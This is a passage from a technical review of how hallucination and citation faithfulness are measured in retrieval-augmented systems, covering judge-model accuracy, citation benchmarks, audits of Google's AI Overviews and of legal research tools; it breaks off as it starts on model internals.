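Tamber and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human labels on several datasets. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of hallucinated summaries that a judge catches and the percentage of faithful summaries that it passes. Random guessing gives 50%. The table covers two of the datasets.

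| Judge | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1, whole summary | 64.4 | 52.6 |
| HHEM-2.1, claim by claim | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 79.8 | 68.8 |

On FaithBench, the public version of Vectara's detector did barely better than chance when it judged whole summaries. This is partly because FaithBench chose its articles using that detector's disagreements with others. But the detector also scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth, even though its training data included RAGTruth's training set. The new leaderboard uses Vectara's commercial version, which may be more accurate.

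Splitting summaries into claims helped HHEM but not the larger judges. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-4o scored 73.0% claim by claim and 76.6% on whole summaries, though the prompts also differed. Longer answers give a judge more chances to wrongly reject a claim, which may explain some of this. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims will reject a third of faithful 20-claim answers, and one that wrongly rejects 5% will reject 64% of them. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of their checker's advantage to working claim by claim, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the judge handles each claim.

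Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, shows the judge model other summaries of the same article with human annotations attached. With the nine other summaries as examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. The judge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted cases and passed 176 of the 203 clean summaries, but it passed only 50 of the 84 benign additions. The method needs annotated summaries of the same article, so an operator can't use it to check answers about new documents.

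Cheng and colleagues tested the two FACTS judges on 320 responses that people had also rated. Their published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded responses passed, out of 252 | 210 | 183 |
| Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | 33 | 46 |

Gemini missed about half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 caught two-thirds of them, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the responses that people considered grounded. Overall, Gemini agreed with people 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with people 79% of the time, but it would have caught no ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges with a measure that gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses. Still, these are weak results for the judges used by a prominent leaderboard.

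Checkers from 2026 have higher reported agreement with the labels, but the results depend heavily on which labels are used. Yu and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are faulty with the share of faulty answers that the checker flags. On RAGTruth++, their checker scored 0.776 and the best alternative scored 0.424. On their own relabelled set, the scores were 0.845 and 0.724. A detector by Hu and colleagues that uses the model's internal activity scored 0.77 and 0.82 on answers from two Llama models. Those scores are based on the original labels, so they aren't comparable with Yu and colleagues' results.

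Missing labels can also make an accurate judge seem inaccurate. When Niu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check the RAGTruth responses, it flagged 97.9% of those that humans had labelled faulty, but fewer than half of its flags matched a human label. They took this as a sign that it raised too many false alarms. Some of the unmatched flags were probably correct, given how many more errors the later annotators found.

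### How far judge error could change a ranking

Suppose that a share s of a model's responses is truly grounded. The judges pass a share a of the grounded responses and a share b of the ungrounded ones. The model's score is then

score = a·s + b·(1 − s)

Ignoring the second stage of judging, averaging the two FACTS judges gives a = 0.78 and b = 0.42, so the score is 0.42 + 0.36s. If the judges made errors at the same rates for every model, the ranking would be correct, but the gaps between models would shrink to about a third of their true size. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5.2-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro would then reflect a true difference of about 14 points.

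The error rates probably differ between models. By this formula, even a model with no grounded responses would score 42, yet o3 scored 36.2. Either many of its responses failed the second stage, or the judges treated them more harshly than the responses in the validation set. Even fairly small differences in treatment can separate two models' scores. If two models each ground 80% of their responses, and the judges wrongly fail 22% of one model's grounded responses and 28.5% of the other's, the first will lead by 5.2 points. The judges might treat the models differently because their responses differ in length or phrasing. The published margins of error, about two points either way, reflect how precisely the test measures the judges' verdicts and would not reveal such a bias.

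The reported drop in grounding from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro may therefore be real or may come from the judges. It is hard to believe that the judges alone produced the 38-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. If the two models were equally faithful, the judges would have to wrongly fail o3's grounded responses at a rate nearly 48 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same set of responses, so that only the judge changed. The set contained 511 responses per model, including the judges' own, and human-annotated examples guided each judge. The table gives the number of responses each judge considered hallucinated.

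| Model under test | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The rate for o3-mini is 5.7% with one judge model and 18.4% with another. The order of the models varies less between judges. Llama 4 Maverick came last with every judge, including itself, and the top two swapped places once. o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each ranked the other first, although researchers worry that judge models favour their own answers.

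Vectara's original leaderboard ranked 16 of the 45 possible pairs of FaithBench's ten models in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed six. A random order would reverse half the pairs on average. Some of the leaderboard's 16 reversals may be due to FaithBench's unusual choice of articles, but a leaderboard that reverses about a third of the pairs isn't reliable enough for choosing between two models with similar scores.

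An operator could instead have people check answers about her own documents, but this would take many checks. By the usual statistical standards, she would need about 430 checked answers from each model to tell one that fails on 5% of answers from one that fails on 10%.

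## Benchmarks of citation and attribution

Many RAG systems cite a passage after each sentence so that a reader can check the sentence without searching every retrieved document. The retrieved documents can fully support an answer that cites the wrong passage, so researchers score citations separately from the answer as a whole.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the benchmark from which the standard measures come. Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages, taken together, support the whole sentence. A sentence without a citation scores zero.

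Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a sentence that passes the recall test. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence on its own and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage. If two passages each support the sentence on their own, both citations count, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

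Suppose the museum's system retrieves the notice of closing times, the rule that last entry is 45 minutes before closing, and a history of the building. It writes three sentences with four citations:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum closes at 17:00. | Notice, history | Yes | Notice |
| Last entry is at 16:15. | Notice, entry rule | Yes | Both |
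| Admission is free on Sundays. | None | No | None |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. The citation to the history doesn't count towards precision, because the history contains nothing about closing times and the notice is enough without it. Both citations for the last-entry time count, because the two passages support it only when combined.

If the model had cited only the entry rule to support the last-entry time, recall would fall to 1/3. Precision would also be 1/3, because that citation would score zero even though the rule is half of the evidence.

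ALCE uses an entailment model, trained to decide whether one text supports another, for all these decisions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't recognise partial support, so it gives lower precision scores than human raters would. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores under both ALCE's definition of precision and a revised one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under the revised one, while its recall differed by less than three points. Precision scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

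### ALCE's results from 2023

ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions with several right answers, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists (such as films with the actress Gong Li), and ELI5 has questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives recall and then precision, as percentages, for models that received five 100-word passages. In the last row, ChatGPT answered from memory, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence.

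| Model | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.5 / 75.6 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 44.0 / 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 73.6 / 72.5 | 20.5 / 20.9 | 51.1 / 50.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9 / 61.3 | 15.1 / 15.6 | 38.3 / 37.9 |
| ChatGPT, citations added later | 26.7 / 26.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 15.5 / 15.5 |

On ASQA, ChatGPT gave 38.3% of the expected answers from memory and 40.4% when given passages. But citation recall was 47 points lower for the responses written from memory, so a reader could have checked far fewer of their sentences.

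The five passages contained 56.8% of ASQA's expected answers. ChatGPT left out at least 16% of the expected answers even though they were in its input. These omissions are generation errors, but omitting an answer does not by itself make a response unfaithful.

The entailment model agreed with human verdicts on recall 85.1% of the time and on precision 77.6%. Its errors mostly cancelled out in the averages, with ChatGPT's recall on ASQA at 74.7% in the human evaluation and 75.3% in the automatic one. They cancelled out less when Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers and kept the one with the best automatic recall, which raised the automatic score by 8.6 points and the human score by only 4.6.

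Researchers still use ALCE to test training methods. *FineRef* (2026) compares its results with ChatGPT and GPT-4 scores that match those from 2023, so the comparison does not cover current commercial models.

### Newer models and invented quotations

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions, each about one scientific paper. The models had to support their claims with quotations, and a program checked whether each quotation appeared in the paper. The table shows five of the models. An "expected" passage is one the benchmark lists as evidence for the question.

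| Model | Quotations found in the paper | Citations matching an expected passage | Factual accuracy, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 71.6% | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 64.7% | 4.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 72.3% | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.9% | 56.9% | 4.98 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.0% | 66.0% | 4.75 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers earned a perfect score for accuracy, but the program couldn't find nearly one in five of their quotations in the paper. Poor retrieval can't explain a quotation that appears nowhere in the paper. Some of these failures may be harmless, since the model might have paraphrased a sentence or repaired text garbled by the PDF conversion. The accuracy scores may also be less reliable because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and a Gemini model graded the answers.

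Imran and Solanky, of the software company Khoj, call the middle column citation precision, but it differs from ALCE's measure. In their version, a quotation that supports the claim still counts against the model if the benchmark doesn't list the passage it came from.

*Citation Failure* (2025) separates failing to cite from failing to answer by also scoring citations on correct responses alone. Even in correct responses, all the models it tested missed evidence in complex cases, especially passages needed for earlier reasoning steps. For example, a model asked where a film's director was born might cite the passage that gives the birthplace but not the one that names the director.

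### HalluHard and models that find their own sources

ALCE's main tests supply the passages, whereas *HalluHard* lets some models search the web. *HalluHard* has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model's prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for its factual claims.

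For the three fields other than coding, a judge model extracts claims from the responses, fetches the sources and judges each claim's reference and content separately. The reference fails if the source doesn't exist or its details are wrong, and the content fails if the source doesn't support the claim. In the paper's example, a claim correctly cites the SimpleQA benchmark but describes it as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The reference passes, but the content fails because SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

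A claim counts as a hallucination if either verdict is a failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average rate across the four fields was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For coding, the judge checks whole responses for invented packages and functions, so the average combines claim-level and response-level rates. Excluding coding, the average with search is 30.6%. Opus's coding rate rose from 25.7% without search to 29.0% with it.

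*HalluHard* gives the two kinds of failure separately for research questions, as percentages of claims:

| Model | Reference failed | Content failed | Either failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |

Subtracting the reference failures from the last column gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. Search cut this share from 45.4% to 22.6% for Opus, but only from 47.2% to 46.2% for GPT-5.2, so almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from fewer reference failures.

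These percentages don't isolate generation errors, because the models did their own searching. A model may have seen only an abstract or a search snippet, partly because of the trouble with PDFs, while the judge can read the full paper. If the model guessed at the rest, the missing text is a retrieval error. *HalluHard* can't show in how many of the 22.6% the model had the relevant text and misreported it.

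The judge is also less reliable on content than on references. On roughly 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content. The two annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. The judge receives only about 1,500 words of selected text for each claim, so it may sometimes miss the supporting passage.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in research reports that models wrote from their own web searches. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and 81–96% of citations led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to them. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus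 4.6.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that too much retrieved material overloads the models, which would make many of these failures generation errors. But the method of pairing claims with citations may also contribute to the failures. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it as well, so a page can fail because of a sentence that the citation was not meant to cover.

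### Did the model use the passage it cites?

All of these benchmarks test whether a source supports a claim. As the earlier Berlin example showed, a claim can pass this test whether the model took it from the source or from memory. When the passage is correct and supports the claim, the reader still gets a true answer and a way to check it. The origin of the claim matters mainly when the facts change and the model's memory is out of date.

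Wallat and colleagues call attaching a citation after the fact post-rationalization. They tested for it with Command R+, a model built for RAG, on Natural Questions. The model first answered each question from five passages, with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. They reasoned that a model that cites the source it used should not cite the altered passage.

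When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage came from an unrelated document. The rate was 57% if the passage was relevant but the first answer hadn't cited it, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else. These rates measure how often the model cited a passage for a phrase that had been added to it, which is different from the share of ordinary citations that a model attaches after the fact. Wallat and colleagues nevertheless describe up to 57% of citations as post-rationalized.

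Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

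Planting the words in a relevant passage that the first answer hadn't cited moved the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on a third Wikipedia-based set and 2.9% on RAGTruth. Without the planted words, the rate was zero, because the input was identical to the original and the model always gives the same output for the same input.

These rates are far below 57%, which the citation format may partly explain. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could cite both. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every claim, including those whose planted words didn't reappear. The models differ too, so it's unclear from these two studies how common the behaviour is.

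Both studies show that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have learned who played the Joker from the Ledger article, then chosen its citation by looking for similar wording. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the model could be following the prompt when it cites the altered passage, since that passage contains the claim's words. They didn't check by hand how often that explanation fits.

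In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) give some support to the idea of a separate citation step. Their measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the model's decision to cite relies heavily on finding the same name in the question and the document, and can run in parallel with producing the answer.

### Changing the fact in the cited passage

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where claims come from. As in the experiments on knowledge conflicts, they changed a fact, usually a date, throughout the passages and asked the model again. They classed a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value.

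On ASQA, the share of classifiable claims that came from the model's memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four largest models still attached a citation to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% for shifts of two to five years and 17.6% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date might still have relied on the original passage, so the smaller shifts probably give a better estimate for ordinary use. However, even small shifts create a conflict that correct documents often don't.

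Abbas and colleagues also ran an entailment model on these claims, and it did no better than chance at identifying the ones made from memory. They argue that support checks can't detect such claims because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. This is true of unedited documents, where memory and passage give the same date and even a perfect checker could confirm only that the passage supports the claim. But in this test the passages no longer contained the remembered date, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch, and the entailment model's failure to do so is evidence that it is a weak one.

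## Audits of deployed search and research products

Auditors test products that people already use, such as Google's search summaries or the research tools that law firms buy. They submit questions, save the answers and check them against the cited pages. Unlike the researchers in the citation experiments, who chose the passages and could edit them, auditors can't edit the pages before the system reads them, and they can't see the retrieved context.

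### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries at the top of Google's search results, which a version of its Gemini model writes from web pages. Google has reported more than two billion users for them, and it maintains that they generally don't hallucinate the way other language models might. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested this claim with 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches (7,583) and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. About half of the searches were about sport, so the sample isn't typical of what people ask.

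The language model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into atomic claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page that its overview cited. The researchers excluded 92 overviews that had no claims or no readable pages, which left 98,020 claims, and each received one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly. | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
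| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms. | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (A page gives that time for 2025.) |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree. | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. (One page gives 2023.) |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it. | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (It loops around the Moon without entering orbit.) |
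| Omitted | No cited page mentions it. | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival. |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, for a total of 11.0%. Omitted claims are 2.6 times as common as incorrect ones. RAGTruth's annotators had also found more baseless additions than conflicts.

The 11.0% depends on what the researchers counted as supported. They accepted the Oscars claim, although a strict reader would reject it because the page describes a different year. If they had counted every vague claim as unsupported, the total would be 15.4%.

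To check the verifier, two annotators relabelled 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and their final labels matched it on 98. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted", so the verifier seems to raise few false alarms. The check is much weaker evidence about missed errors, because it covered only 40 of the 87,204 claims that passed, and in both disagreements the verifier's label was too generous. If 5% of the passed claims lacked support, the total would rise from 11% to between 15% and 16%.

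The method can also overstate the share of unsupported claims, because the researchers didn't read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, many of which block automated readers. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is too generous for the incorrect claims, because support from an unread page wouldn't remove a contradiction on another cited page. If the unread pages supported only the omitted claims, the share would be about 6.7%.

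The second problem is that the researchers' program often read pages hours or days after the overview appeared, and some had changed by then. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mostly because its searches were about the weather and the forecasts had since changed. Few overviews were in this category, so it had little effect on the total.

### More correct answers, fewer that the links support

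Oumi, an AI start-up, audited the same product at the request of the New York Times. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. According to the Times report, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

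Multiplying these figures gives the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported, which was about 54% in October and about 40% in February. Oumi itself reports 39% for Gemini 3. A reader in February was therefore more likely to get the right answer but less likely to be able to confirm the whole overview from its links.

Some of the wrong answers came with a link to a page that had the right answer. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among 165 members, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a case in which Google was asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. It found the right tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

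Other errors came from the sources. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year is 1986. One linked page didn't give a year, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. The context was probably insufficient for this question, and a careful answer would have mentioned the disagreement.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Wrong answers in SimpleQA affect the accuracy figures of 85% and 91%, but matter much less for the 37% and 56%, because checking whether a page supports a claim doesn't require an answer key. Google prefers a smaller version of SimpleQA whose answers its researchers checked, but Oumi points out that Gemini's scores on the two versions differ by only about three points.

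The second objection is stronger. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had failed, so the set contains more hard and obscure questions than ordinary use does and may exaggerate both kinds of failure. The choice of questions doesn't explain the change between the two rounds, since both used the same ones.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It developed HallOumi, a model that checks claims against sources, and sells a platform for building similar models, which it advertises in its account of the audit. An unreleased version of HallOumi judged whether the links supported each claim. A person checked its verdicts on 25 correct overviews and found few errors, but that is a small sample for validating a headline figure.

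The rise from 37% to 56% might also have occurred because the overviews got longer. If errors were independent, about 80% more claims per overview would alone account for the whole rise. The rise therefore doesn't prove that Gemini 3 misreports its sources more often than Gemini 2 did.

### How 11% of claims fits with 56% of answers

Xu and colleagues' 11% is a share of claims, while Oumi's 56% is a share of answers. Xu and colleagues also report that 41.9% of overviews had no unsupported claims, so 58.1% had at least one, which is close to Oumi's figure. The average overview made 13 claims. If errors were independent, only about 22% of overviews would have been fully supported, so the errors must cluster in certain overviews.

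However, Oumi found that 33% of individual claims lacked support, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found, so the similarity between the answer-level figures is partly a coincidence. At Oumi's rate, an overview with two independent claims would be fully supported only 45% of the time. The overviews Oumi checked therefore probably made far fewer claims than those about trending searches.

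Differences between the tests could explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues searched the full text of each cited page, while Oumi searched only the passage that the link highlights, so a claim would fail Oumi's test if its support was elsewhere on the page. Oumi's questions were also harder, and the two audits used different judge models.

### Medical questions

A third audit found even weaker support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with physician-written scoring criteria for each question. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

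The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and used the public version of HallOumi to check it against the pages cited beside it. They could score only about half of the 24,060 statements. Another 20.8% made factual claims with no citation, and most of the rest were headings or conversational text. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the scored statements as supported. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

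People checked 100 of these verdicts and found HallOumi too strict. It had passed 51 of the 67 statements that they considered supported (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and rejected 30 of the other 33 (a specificity of 90.9%). The researchers then used a standard formula to estimate the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

These values give 0.380 / 0.670, or 56.7%. The margin of error is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the sample was only 100.

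Even the top of that range is far below the 94.8% support rate that Xu and colleagues found for health claims. Their figure comes from only 74 overviews, but the difference is too large for the small sample alone to explain.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | SimpleQA | HealthBench |
| Where support could come from | Any page the overview cited | Highlighted passages on cited pages | Pages cited beside the statement |
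| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | Unreleased HallOumi | Public HallOumi |
| Supported | 89.0% of claims | 67% of claims | 47.1% of statements, or 56.7% corrected |

The second row of the table probably explains part of the difference. If an overview about the museum gives the right closing time but links it to a page on the building's history, then cites the notice two sentences later, Xu and colleagues would pass the closing time and Agnoli and colleagues would fail it. The low medical figure therefore includes misplaced citations as well as claims that no cited page supports.

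Harder questions may explain more of the gap, since support fell from 52.2% on questions with few scoring criteria to 46.3% on those with many. Question length seems to matter less, since support rose only to 49.9% when the researchers limited the set to single questions of up to 44 words.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher on accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as those with citations (39.2%).

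The researchers offer three possible reasons. The web pages may be out of date or out of line with medical consensus, Gemini may answer mostly from parametric knowledge, or it may write the answer first and find citations afterwards. They can't tell which is right without comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. Noise in the measurements could also hide a relationship. HallOumi's labels differed from people's on about one statement in five, and the average overview with citations had only about four statements it could score, so the support rate for a single overview is very rough.

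### Legal research tools

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources, and companies have marketed RAG products to them as a solution to invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two products from its rival Thomson Reuters. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they couldn't later choose the ones the tools got wrong.

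People with legal training graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. A second grader agreed with the first on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers. The percentages below are approximate.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
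|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Excluding incomplete answers, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 45% of its answers, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. The two look equally reliable in the last column only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a mistake. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents.

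Many of the errors misdescribed a real document that the tool had found:

| What the tool wrote | What the cited case contains |
|---|---|
| Westlaw: in *Robers v. U.S.*, the Supreme Court established that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money. | The court held the opposite. |
| Westlaw: *Doo v. Packwood* found a restriction on the use of a building potentially unenforceable. | The trial court found that, and the appeal court reversed it. |
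| Westlaw: in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court recognised users' rights in the digital content they created. | The court was describing an announcement by the defendant. |
| Lexis+ AI: a Missouri law makes it an offence to camp on state land without permission. | The state's Supreme Court struck the law down in that case. |

In the last three rows, the answer resembles something in the case but misidentifies its role. An opinion repeats the parties' arguments and the lower court's decision before reaching its own conclusion, so a model has to work out whose view each paragraph presents. Retrieval could also cause this mistake. If the system cut the opinion into passages and supplied only the one describing the trial court's ruling, the model never received the reversal. The researchers could read the whole case but couldn't see which passages the tool had selected, so they couldn't tell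 whether the model had misread the opinion or retrieval had left out the relevant passage.

The 17–33% range also includes answers that were faithful to a bad source. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "grounded" only if its citations lead to the law that currently applies. An accurate summary of an overruled case would therefore count as a hallucination, though it would count as faithful in most studies of faithfulness.

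These results are more than two years old. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024 and Westlaw in May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon afterwards. The journal version (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range, so it isn't newer evidence.

The closest newer test, by the evaluation company Vals AI, compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with human lawyers. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the tools were at least as accurate as the lawyers. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the test had 200 questions and that the tools had more trouble with those that covered several jurisdictions.

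Vals AI's legal research test can't be used to update the 2024 rates. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were absent. Vals also scored whether an answer was substantially correct and whether citations supported it, rather than counting every answer with a false statement.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the 2024 study because of its age, but it also mentions *U.S. v. Farris*. In that April 2026 case, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The case is evidence that errors still occur, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often.

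### Cited pages and retrieved context

An auditor compares an answer with the pages it cites, but whether the model made a generation error depends on the retrieved context, which may differ from those pages. Suppose an overview gives a museum's closing time as 18:00 and links to a notice that gives 17:00. If the model received the notice and answered from memory, it made a generation error. But the system may have retrieved an old travel guide that it didn't cite, or a copy of the museum's page saved before the hours changed. The answer would be faithful to what the model received, even though the linked page contradicts it.

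Magesh and colleagues noticed Westlaw repeating rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. In one answer about a doctrine of equity, an uncited sentence matched the wording of a Missouri case that appeared only in the list of search results below the answer. They suspect that Westlaw writes the answer first, then adds citations in a second pass and suppresses any case with a warning flag. If so, the answer drew on retrieved text that its citations omit, and the claims most likely to be wrong are the hardest to check because their sources are not cited.

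The text that Gemini receives when it writes Google's overviews may also differ from the text of the cited pages. According to Xu and colleagues, the weather figures came from a live data feed, not from the text of those pages. Oumi acknowledges that it can't know exactly what text Gemini receives. It assumed that the context included the highlighted passages, page titles and addresses, but says Gemini may also have used other text from those pages, or sources that the overview didn't list. In the Yo-Yo Ma case, Gemini might have received only part of the list of 165 members, without his name. *HalluHard*, whose models also ran their own searches, doesn't establish exactly what text they received either.

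Even when a linked page supports a claim, the model may not have used that page. Google found in its own tests that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, and says its AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search. A model that is right most of the time without search could write many correct overviews from memory, and some of the linked pages would agree by chance.

The 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicts are the best candidates for generation errors with a correct document, since the system had at least found the page. The true rate of such errors could be lower, because some of the pages may have changed or been wrong themselves, or higher, because many of the 7.0% of claims that the cited page doesn't mention may be embellishments, which are also generation errors.

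Outsiders can't easily test how a page affects Google's AI Overviews by editing the page and repeating the search, as researchers do in the laboratory. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same search on different days, 0.06% had identical text and 0.24% had the same set of links. A changed answer could therefore come from the edit, from different sources or from chance. Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by releasing the exact text that Gemini received for a sample of overviews.

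## Measurements inside the model

Auditors of commercial products can't see the retrieved context, let alone what the model does with it. With an open-weight model, researchers can record every number the model computes between receiving the museum's notice and writing a closing time. They can also change some of these numbers and run the model again.

### Attention heads, feed-forward layers and the running sum

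A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running sum, a long list of numbers to which every layer adds twice:

x_l = x_{l−1} + a_l + m_l

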